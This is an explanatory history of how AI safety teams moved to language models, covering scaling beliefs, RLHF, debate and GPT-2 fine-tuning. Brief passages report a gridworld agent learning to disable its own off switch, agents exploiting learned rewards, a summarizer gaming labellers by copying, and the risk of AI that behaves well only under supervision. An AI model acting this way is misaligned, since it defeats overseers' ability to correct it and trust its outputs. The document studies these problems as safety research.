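# Belief in Scaling and the Move of AI Safety Teams to Language Models

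## The scaling hypothesis and four explanations for moving early

AI safety researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them. In 2017 they mostly studied game-playing agents, imaginary robots and abstract theory. By about 2024 most of the field was studying language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some safety teams at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that makes ChatGPT, switched to language models well before their colleagues there. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, worked on them from the start. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, two safety teams switched at different times. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the same city, switched late.

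The popular explanation is that early movers expected neural networks to become generally capable if people simply made them much bigger, and latecomers did not. That may well be right, but early movers also tended to work close to the people building the models and to have the computers and engineers they needed. Some also had research plans that required a machine one could talk to. Distinguishing these explanations requires some definitions.

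### Agents, language models and the safety research of 2017

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that, at each step, observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts it to collect as much reward as it can. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind built a set of tiny test environments for such agents, on boards of at most ten cells by ten. In one of them the agent has to cross a warehouse. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. The direct route includes a cell that, half the time, freezes the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps, which leaves it about 100 points down. A button off the route disables the freezing, but going to press it makes the walk longer. An agent that maximises reward learns to press the button, and so to disable its own off switch. The researchers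 kept a second score, hidden from the agent, for what they actually wanted. The two learning algorithms they tried did well on the visible score and poorly on the hidden one in problems of this kind.

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen describes how these predictions improve during training, measuring error in bits per character (fewer bits means better guesses). Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. The error falls to around 5 once the model has learned how common each letter and space is, and to 3 or 4 once it can spell. At about 2, its sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. People score roughly 0.7 on the same task. The remaining gap comes from hard cases, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character who died ten sentences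 ago can speak. Branwen argues that a model has to learn something about the world to close that gap.

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model, on a smaller, chosen set of examples or on a reward, to shift its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) toward a particular behaviour. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's comparisons of outputs. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, but it requires access to the parameters and people who know how to run a large model without damaging it.

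In 2017, people worried mainly about agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had tried to turn the field's general fears into five problems ready for experiment, and it illustrated each with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. It cannot ask a human about every stray object, it might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, and what it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. The paper described systems that only output a recommendation, including speech systems, as having "relatively limited potential to cause harm". By that reasoning, a text predictor looks safer than an agent.

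*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 22 May 2018) surveyed the field a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-1, its first large text predictor. They called reinforcement learning the most promising framework for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey covers MIRI's work on decision theory and the logic of agents that reason about themselves, and DeepMind's and OpenAI's work on side effects and gameable rewards. It also covers work associated with CHAI on machines that infer what a person wants, and work at the Australian National University, the surveyors' own institution, based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly intelligent agent. It has one sentence on attempts to explain what text and speech networks have learned, and briefly mentions Jilk's argument that systems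 with real command of language would be a sign that AGI is near.

### What believing in scaling means

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally capable mainly through more parameters, data and compute, without major new ideas. It has a stronger and a weaker version, and people switch between them.

The weak form of the scaling hypothesis is that networks make fewer errors as they get bigger and are trained on more text with more computation, and that this improvement does not suddenly stop. Researchers can measure the improvement and fit a formula to it, called a scaling law. Someone can accept all of these measurements and still expect text prediction to level off well short of general intelligence.

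The strong form of the scaling hypothesis holds that scale is nearly enough. Branwen argues that once there is an architecture that one can apply more or less uniformly, larger networks trained on more varied problems will develop more sophisticated behaviour by themselves, because general skill is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. Addition is the essay's best illustration. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums more easily than it can represent the procedure for adding, but it cannot memorise every sum on the internet. It learns to add only when it has enough capacity and has seen so many examples that adding is the easiest way to predict the answers.

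Branwen uses "weak scaling hypothesis" more narrowly, for the view that the essay attributes to DeepMind. On that view, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding a brain module by module, and each module then improves with scale. DeepMind did use a lot of compute when it found something that scaled, as with its board-game player AlphaZero. But in Branwen's reading, it didn't expect one simple method to be enough on its own.

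It was reasonable to doubt the strong form of the scaling hypothesis in 2018. Branwen had doubted it too, and lists ways it might have failed. Learning to reason might have required more text than exists, or absurdly larger computers. The architecture might have been unable to handle abstraction at any size. The models might have kept learning facts indefinitely without getting better at thinking. As far as Branwen knew, nobody had made numerical predictions of where the new abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model, would appear.

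Even a firm believer in the strong form did not necessarily have a reason to change jobs. "They believed in scaling" usually combines three beliefs: that scaling will work, that it will work soon, and that safety research on the resulting models is useful. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Branwen credits with foreseeing much of this, forecast in 1998 that computers able to rival a human would become affordable in the 2020s, but that forecast was no reason to start working on text predictors in 1998. Faith in compute also doesn't settle what to use it for. Rich Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that people who favour scaling like to cite, but according to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Sutton is decidedly unconvinced by language models.

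People most often leave out the belief about usefulness. A researcher could have expected enormous language models within five years and still seen no point in studying the small ones of 2018, which were too weak to deceive anybody and might have had little in common with their successors. A good theorist who retrains as an engineer may also be mediocre at it for a long time. Conversely, somebody who thinks language models will never amount to general intelligence may still find them useful for experiments because they take instructions in English.

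### Dating a move

Three markers can date a group's move: its first safety paper on language models, its first standing team for them, and the first year in which they make up most of its output. These often give different dates. A first paper tends to date a move too early, because it may be one person's side project or a failed attempt that nobody followed up for two years. A standing team is better evidence of commitment, since someone had to pay for it, but a university group may never have formal teams, and a company may set one up long before it publishes anything. The majority-of-output marker is the hardest to fake and usually gives the latest date, but it depends on what one counts. If a laboratory has two safety teams that moved at different times, a single date for the laboratory would not describe either team's move.

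Whether a safety group moved early depends on when the rest of the field moved. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts papers at five large AI conferences and finds that language models overtook reinforcement learning as a topic during 2024. By that standard, a safety group that moved in 2020 was about four years ahead of the field, and one that moved in 2023 was barely ahead.

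According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI was known for, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. A surge in papers about chatbots would shrink that share even if every theorist kept working on the same problems, so the drop does not show that theorists switched to language models. The markers therefore have to be applied to each group separately. Old problems can also persist after the move to language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds, and it counts as language-model work here because the system under test is a language model.

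### Four explanations

The belief explanation holds that teams moved early because they expected scaling to work. Branwen argues something similar about whole laboratories. In his view, Google Brain (Google's other AI laboratory at the time) and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people, and lacked only OpenAI's conviction. That is an outsider's reading, and it concerns capability teams, which work on making AI systems able to do more. A safety team may not share its employer's opinions. If belief moved safety teams, then believers without compute should still have moved early, by using small models or borrowed access, or by writing about systems they could not run. The other explanations don't give outsiders with little money and no special need for language a reason to move first.

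The closeness explanation is that teams moved early because they worked beside capability teams and saw results before the public did. If so, the date of a move should depend on when people saw the results. Sceptics who work near a capability team should move soon after a striking unpublished result, before convinced believers at another institution, who don't see it until it is published.

The engineering explanation is that teams moved early because they had the compute, code and engineers to train or fine-tune large models. If so, a wave of teams should move within months whenever access gets easier, for instance when a company starts selling access to its model or somebody releases a model's parameters for download, even if nobody had changed their mind about scaling beforehand.

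The agenda explanation is that some teams moved early because their safety methods required conversation with people. Debate is the clearest example. In this proposal, which Everitt and colleagues already mention in their 2018 survey, two AIs argue and a human judges which was more truthful and useful. Researchers can mock up a debate with pictures or board games, but the method is meant for questions that people argue about in words. By contrast, an assistance game, a formal model in which a machine helps a person while uncertain about what the person wants, works well on a grid. If this explanation is right, two teams in the same laboratory, with the same computers and the same opinions about scaling, should act differently when only one team's method needs language. That team should start working with language models even while the available ones are too poor to do the job.

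Business researchers have studied a similar question with much better data. Kaplan (2008), in *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives*, followed 71 communications firms through the arrival of fibre optics and found that the chief executive's outlook, the firm's capabilities and its incentives were each separately associated with later investment in the technology. Firms changed most when all three were aligned, and the chief executive's outlook could make up for what the organisation lacked. *Cognition and Renewal*, a related study of the timing of entry, found that firms entered sooner when their chief executives paid attention to the new technology, and that attention to existing technology was associated with slower progress. Communications firms are very different from AI safety teams, but the findings make it rather unlikely that a single explanation will be enough, and they show that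 belief can have its own effect even after accounting for resources.

### Why the question is hard, and the trouble with hindsight

Kaplan studied 71 firms. In AI safety, perhaps half a dozen organisations matter for this question, each with a few teams at most, which is too few to test four explanations statistically. The evidence has to come from the details of particular cases, especially those where the explanations imply different outcomes.

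Such cases are rare because the causes occur together and also produce one another. Belief brings in compute. Branwen points out that OpenAI restructured itself to take investors' money largely because it was betting on scale. Closeness produces belief, because watching a model do something on a colleague's screen is persuasive. If a researcher saw a result, became convinced and then moved, the belief and closeness explanations are both true, and only the dates can show which cause came first.

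People also took their views with them when they moved between groups. The title page of *Concrete Problems* lists Dario Amodei and Chris Olah at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. Amodei later worked at OpenAI and left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic. A new group founded by such people that works on language models from its first day is hardly a separate case, because its founders may have already made that move at their previous group.

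Memory can also mislead. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that, once an event has happened, people overrate how well they could have foreseen it and even misremember their own predictions, as *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) recounts. In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategy and, two years later, to recall what it had been. Of the later accounts, 58 percent did not match the earlier ones. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined that study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and thought its conclusion too pessimistic, arguing that recollections are usable if the measure that collects them is reliable enough. Recollections in podcasts come without such a reliability check.

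Amodei has given different dates for his belief in scaling. In the 2026 interview he told Patel that he has held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said the document was not about language models in particular and that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but GPT-1 came out in June 2018. Later in the conversation he said that when he first saw the scaling, in 2019, he thought it was "a 50/50 thing". At a Council on Foreign Relations event he dated his group's recognition of scaling to 2019 and 2020. These statements are more or less consistent if a general faith in compute came first and the evidence from language came later. But whether his belief appears to precede OpenAI's first safety work on language models depends on which statement one uses.

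Documents from the time are better evidence, and sometimes surprising. Branwen's essay lists Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the handful of diehards who saw the scaling of neural networks coming. During a lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) published some of Sutskever's emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In February 2016 he wrote that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce ideas, and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017 he was crediting 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. A month later he thought there might be a real chance of AGI within a decade, but he still listed several missing ideas and expected the right algorithm to come out of agents competing in a simulation. So in mid-2017 Sutskever believed in compute and expected it to bring results soon, but the emails show no sign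 that he was betting on language models. The emails are also slanted, because OpenAI chose which ones to release and the 2017 ones were requests to a funder for several thousand more processors.

Belief in scaling should count as a cause of a move only if someone documented it before the move, in an email, memo, forecast or dated post. Branwen made the same demand of the sceptics, asking whether they had predicted "in writing" capabilities like GPT-3's. This rule unfairly favours people who blog and companies whose internal documents become public through lawsuits. It will miss a researcher who was sure about scaling in 2018 but never wrote it down.

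## 2015 to 2017: human feedback in games and a failed attempt with language

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, published his first post about training AI on human judgments in 2015, while he was a doctoral student. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He worked on alignment, which he later defined to the podcast host Daniel Filan as getting an AI to try to do what people want it to do.

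After the release of ChatGPT, Christiano described a view he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible plan was to have people rate an AI's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the AI to take actions they rated highly. The alternative he had in mind was to formally describe human values, or a machine that accepts correction, and build that description into the AI.

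He expected his own plan to have problems. People often can't tell whether an action will turn out well, and an AI might behave well under supervision and then do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He was interested in one remedy, iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with help from AI assistants and the AI then learns from the combined answer. But all such remedies required an AI to learn from slow, expensive human judgments. As he remembers it, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many safety researchers, thought that was impractical, so they had little interest in the deeper problems that might follow. He wanted to show that learning from human judgments was affordable.

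### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Christiano published an argument for working with existing AI methods. He thought it might be possible to build "prosaic" AGI, a system that can do what people do but involves no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the problem of aligning such a system. He wanted it to be the largest part of alignment research, although he put the chance of prosaic AGI at only something over 10 percent.

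Christiano argued that if AGI requires no new ideas, it could arrive within 10 or 20 years. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later. He also argued that researchers could start at once, even though they didn't know the details of the eventual design. If the most likely design has a one in four chance of being the right one, researchers who work on that design will, on average, make at least a quarter of the progress they would have made if they had known the answer. And if AGI did require a new idea, it would probably still use many of the existing techniques.

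Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that people had to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that nobody can solve a problem, and that if this one was insoluble, the world needed to know early because it would have to rely on coordination to avoid disaster. The second argument is weaker than the first, because years of failed attempts don't prove that a problem is insoluble, and a lab keen to build AGI could always hope that the next attempt would work.

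Prosaic AGI is close to what the strong scaling hypothesis predicts. The low probability matters for the belief explanation because it shows that Christiano could act on the hypothesis without thinking it was true, or even likely. His argument also gave no particular reason to work on language. He expected prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, and his example of how it might go wrong was an automated company that maximises its profit and ends up manipulating people and influencing governments.

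### How a person's choices become a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested whether learning from human feedback was practical. They trained game-playing agents and simulated robots without giving them access to the score, using the method now called RLHF.

The agent starts out acting more or less at random. A program cuts the agent's behaviour into video clips of one to two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. People can compare clips more consistently than they can score each one, and they don't need to know how to control the agent.

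A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives a number to each moment in a clip, based on what the agent observed and did, and adds the numbers up. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that the person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent. If A is ahead by 1, the probability is 73 percent, and if it is ahead by 2, it is 88 percent. Only the difference matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

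The researchers trained the reward model with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the person's actual choice. If the model gave A a probability of 73 percent, the penalty was about 0.31 if the person picked A and about 1.31 if they picked B. Training adjusted the network to minimise the total penalty over all the comparisons so far. People sometimes slip even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which kept every prediction between 5 and 95 percent.

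The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output in place of the score. While the agent trains, the person keeps comparing new clips of its behaviour, and the reward model keeps learning from the answers. To save the person's time, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs of clips on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

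Collecting comparisons throughout training matters. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of what made play good, and the agent exploited what it missed. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

Researchers had learned rewards from human comparisons before, but in much simpler problems. Christiano and colleagues presented their contribution as scaling this approach up to robots with dozens of moving parts and to Atari games learned from the screen. They also described their method as a special case of an assistance game in which the person can communicate only by stating preferences.

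### Backflips, Atari and a bill of about sixty dollars

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Nobody knew how to write a reward function for the backflip, but after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. A different robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results don't show how well the method works with people who have never seen the system.

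For the other tests, the researchers mostly hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and compared the results with agents that could see the true reward. On eight simulated-robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to come close to those agents. They also tried a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers usually ranged from half as useful as the simulated ones to equally useful. On one task the humans did better, apparently because the researchers had told them to prefer a robot standing upright.

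The Atari results, from 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. With simulated answers, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human answers, the agent playing Q*bert failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the real score. That algorithm has trouble discovering by chance that overtaking earns points, whereas people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. Each human result comes from a single training run, so the exact rankings of games are not very reliable.

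Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine with a single graphics processor and cost roughly $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of human labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Human feedback therefore cost about as much as computing, and the old objection that it was too expensive no longer held, at least for games. A university group could have paid for this, so the engineering explanation explains little at this stage.

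Games also made the method easy to check, because the researchers could hide the score during training and consult it afterwards. A summary or an answer to a question has no such score, so a version of the method for language would have to rely on people's judgments for both training and testing.

### One method, two laboratories

Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. Three of their four co-authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind. By June 2017, both laboratories therefore had people who had made RLHF work. DeepMind's safety researchers went on to use it too, so ignorance of the method can't explain why their teams turned to language on a different timetable from OpenAI's.

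In July 2017, Wiblin asked Amodei how OpenAI compared with DeepMind (*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, 2017). Amodei thought that their views of AI and focus on safety were pretty similar, and that OpenAI was trying to stay smaller. Both concentrated on reinforcement learning across many environments, which in his view set them apart from other institutions.

OpenAI had about 55 staff at the time, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Amodei also did some research that was not strictly about safety, to keep up with where AI was going. He had worked on Universe, a project that let agents play thousands of browser games, and had hoped to use it for safety experiments in which he would train an agent on one racing game, move it to another, and watch how it misbehaved. Technical problems had led OpenAI to scale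 the project back. Safety and capability researchers could hardly have avoided each other in an organisation of that size, so the closeness explanation could apply here, but the work they saw up close was mostly on agents.

### What OpenAI's leaders believed about scale

Two records from the summer of 2017 show what the leaders thought. In the interview with Wiblin, Amodei described a laboratory organised around reinforcement learning. In a June email published by OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever praised big, fast experiments and said that running many experiments in parallel was much less useful. He held a definite belief about scale, that many small experiments could not replace one large one, but he still placed his hopes in agents.

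The remaining evidence is recollection. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei said his views on scaling had formed gradually between 2014 and 2017. At the Chinese technology company Baidu, his job was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He tried adding layers, training for longer and using more data, and the results improved very consistently. At first he assumed this was true only of speech. Shortly before OpenAI started, he met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Over the next few years he saw the same pattern in robotics and in Dota, a team video game.

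As of 2023, Amodei had still not published his document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He had shown it to only a few people, partly inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept his early nuclear work secret. His two descriptions of it differ slightly. In 2023 he told Patel that it listed seven things that matter, though he could no longer recall the last. One was an architecture that lets information flow freely from the distant past. When he listed the seven for Patel again in 2026, he left out architecture and included training time. The document's date is uncertain, but in the 2023 interview he placed it around the time of the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-1 and its successors. That paper appeared in June 2017, which fits his claim that the document dates from 2017 better than his later remark about GPT-1 does.

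Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI "deeply internalized" the importance of computing power around 2017, after several projects had shown consistent returns to scale, and then sought much more compute than it had planned. He lists the projects in a footnote: agents that learn by playing against themselves, robotics, and recurrent networks that model language. He calls the language work the most notable "in retrospect", which suggests that it stood out less clearly in 2017.

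The emails and recollections make it very likely that OpenAI's leaders believed in scale by mid-2017. The evidence that they already believed in scaling language models is much weaker. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 was what really convinced him about language, because people could fine-tune it to do many other tasks. Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who led the work on GPT-1, had by then already helped the safety team try a language model of its own.

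### The language prototype of mid-2017

After the success with games, Christiano wanted to repeat the experiment with language. He recalls thinking that language was the most important area for studying RLHF, and alignment more generally. In mid-2017 Radford helped him build a prototype, but they stopped because they did not think it looked promising enough to scale up. Christiano mentioned this only briefly, years later, without giving the task, the size of the model or the number of comparisons.

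The prototype used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. An LSTM processes a text in order and carries a memory of fixed size from each step to the next, so information from the start of a long passage has to stay in that memory until the end. A transformer can directly access any earlier part of the text within its context window. When Amodei described his document in 2023, he said the weakness of LSTMs was that they cut the model off from the distant past, however much compute one adds.

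RLHF is harder to apply to a poor language model than to a clumsy robot. The robot will sometimes move in roughly the right direction, and a person can reward that. But if a language model writes two incoherent paragraphs, a preference for one of them carries little information about what a good paragraph would be. Amodei made a related point in 2023, when he said that the quality of the models had limited OpenAI's attempts at debate, because a human can't judge an incoherent argument.

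No published record from the time settles why people who believed in scale gave up on a small model because it was bad, when they might have expected a larger one to be better. They may have blamed the architecture, as Amodei's 2023 description would suggest, and seen no point in using more compute on an LSTM. Or they may not yet have believed that scaling would work for language. The second explanation fits the records from 2017 better, and it also fits Amodei's statement that GPT-1 convinced him.

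The attempt itself is easier to explain, because it is what the agenda explanation predicts. Christiano's longer-term plan was amplification, which requires an AI that can help answer hard questions, and he went to language while the available models were still too poor for the job. The conditions behind the other explanations were also largely in place. His manager, Amodei, believed in compute, and Radford was about as close to the frontier of language modelling as anyone. OpenAI did not yet have the infrastructure for fine-tuning large language models, which the safety team later had to build, but Christiano and Radford stopped before that could hold them back, because they lacked a good enough model and their results were poor.

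The prototype led to no paper and no standing team, so it does not meet any of the three markers for dating a move to language models. It does show that at least one safety researcher at OpenAI wanted to make the move a year before GPT-1. Christiano had planned to finish a language version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He estimated that both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

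## 2018 to 2020: some OpenAI safety teams move and others do not

Christiano and Radford gave up on their language prototype in mid-2017. Less than two years later, OpenAI had a safety group that fine-tuned language models, while other safety researchers there were still studying image classifiers and the behaviour of agents. Because these researchers had the same employer and could use the same models and machines, comparing them is a better test of the four explanations than most comparisons between laboratories.

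### The subteams of April 2019

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, hoping to start with RLHF and then go beyond it. Irving (2019) listed four safety subteams in *Safety at OpenAI*, a talk he gave on 24 April of that year.

Reflection asked people questions about what is good and used RLHF to train AI systems on their answers. The team was named for the kind of answer it wanted, one that people would still endorse after thinking it over. Clarity worked on interpretability, which means finding out what a neural network is computing internally. It planned to start by only observing these computations, and perhaps later to train away or remove bad "thoughts". Robustness studied what can still go wrong when the training objective is correct. A system may estimate its own uncertainty poorly, cause a disaster while exploring during training, or behave badly on a few unusual inputs. Foresight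 measured how neural networks improve with scale, partly to find out whether and when AGI might arrive.

On the capability side, Irving listed the video game Dota, robotics, and research on learning algorithms, with natural language further down, next to theorem proving. OpenAI was not yet a language-model company, though GPT-2 had come out two months earlier.

### Debate, and why it needs language

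Irving thought that direct human feedback might fail once AI systems became much better than people at a task, because people could no longer tell which answers were good. Reflection therefore looked for ways to use AI systems to help people supervise AI. One was Christiano's amplification, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed another.

In a debate, two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Suppose they are asked where someone should go on holiday, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to hear the one line of argument that two strong opponents think will decide the question, rather than everything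 about both places. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and "AI Safety via Debate" said that only experiments could show where that is true.

A mathematical example shows how little the judge may have to check. Suppose Alice says how many of the first million or so whole numbers are prime. Checking her answer directly would take about a million tests. To avoid this, Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat this for about 20 rounds until only one number is left. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. A competent Bob will always catch a lie about the total, so Alice does best by telling the truth.

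Irving and his co-authors proved a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single AI's answer without a debate can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Most computer scientists think NP is much smaller than PSPACE. Irving and his co-authors called this an analogy, since real AIs don't play perfectly and real people are not algorithms.

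Irving himself raised a serious difficulty with debate in the 2019 talk. Alice may argue that there are no black swans because Bob could find one if there were. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he is very capable, and the judge may have no way of knowing whether he is. Irving also guessed that debate can align systems far stronger than the judge if the judge's ability is above some threshold, but that below it debate achieves nothing or ends in disaster. He thought that humans were uncomfortably near the threshold, and OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists to study how well people judge.

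The debate paper came out in May 2018, a month before GPT-1, and its only machine experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents argued about which digit a picture showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a small network trained to guess from a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. That is encouraging, but agents can't debate a question like "Should we interview Eve?", one of the paper's samples, by revealing pixels. Irving and his co-authors wrote that their eventual goal was debate in natural language and that they had started with images because dialogue systems were still far from human ability.

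### Irving starts a language team

Irving later explained his interest in language to Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He argued that AI systems should do what people want, and that because people discuss what they want in language, researchers should ask them in language. He, Christiano and Amodei had been working out safety methods as thought experiments and small mathematical models. Several of these methods involved people and machines talking through a problem, and the three researchers could learn little more without trying this in practice. Irving also thought that aligning any system would require language, so it was more practical to study alignment in language alone than in robotics, which would require robots as well.

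That interview is from 2022, but the debate paper and the team's first language paper, from 2019, both give essentially the same reason, so it wasn't invented in hindsight. Christiano had wanted to work on language since 2017, but he recalls that Irving was more convinced of its importance than he was.

In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, which meets the standing-team marker. Christiano's account gives only the year. If Irving started the team before GPT-1 was published in June, he may well have seen drafts of it. If he started it afterwards, OpenAI may have funded this second attempt because of GPT-1, after the first had failed the year before.

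### GPT-2 as a safety project

The new team needed a better language model than GPT-1. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model that people could give feedback to and that was strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Radford collected a larger and more varied set of text, and Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models on it. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters.

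The closeness explanation requires only that safety researchers were close to the results, but some of OpenAI's helped to produce them. Many of their colleagues had doubted that language alone would lead very far, and GPT-2 made them reconsider. Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to AGI. So much of the company came to believe strongly in scaling language models only after the safety team had started working on them, and partly because of that work.

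Some critics in the AI safety community have since argued that Amodei and his colleagues used safety as an excuse for capability work. OpenAI did have other motives. In April 2019, the month of Irving's talk, its researchers flew to Seattle to show an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who had doubts about Microsoft's planned investment in the company. But Christiano had tried to apply human feedback to language in 2017, before there was an impressive model or anyone to sell it to, so the safety motive was probably genuine.

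### Fine-tuning GPT-2, and the model that copied

The team published its first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). It applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

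The method is the one that Christiano and others had used on Atari games, with a few changes. People picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two clips, since reading the prompt takes time and they might as well get more out of it. The reward model started out as a copy of the language model, because it had to understand text. The researchers also added a penalty to stop the system drifting too far from ordinary English:

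R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the model in training gives that text, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers scaled the scores so that texts from the original model had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For news articles they set β to 0.1. If training has made a summary ten times as probable, the penalty is about 0.23, and the summary has to score at least that much higher to make up for it. Without any penalty, a model trained to sound positive produced strings of words like "easily easily easily".

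On the fiction tasks, hired labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original 88 percent of the time for happy continuations and 86 percent for descriptive ones. Training on 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference.

Summarization was harder, although the scores were high. After training on 60,000 human labels, the model produced summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent of the time for news articles. It did this mostly by copying, taking 71 percent of its sentences straight from the source on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. It was somewhat selective about what it copied, and nearly always skipped the greeting when a post began with "hi" or "hello". But the same labellers slightly preferred the output of a trivial program that took the first three sentences of each text.

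Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to avoid saying anything false, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, the copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news ones, while the original GPT-2 was accurate in 6 of each. The second is that labellers in a hurry can check whether a sentence appears in the source much faster than they can judge a paraphrase. The researchers agreed with one another about the best of four texts roughly 60 percent of the time, and with the labellers less than half the time. They concluded that poor data was their main obstacle, and that collecting labels while the model was training had made the problem difficult to notice.

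A more alarming accident than the copying came from a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote fluent English, but it was trained to produce the text people rated lowest. Because labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

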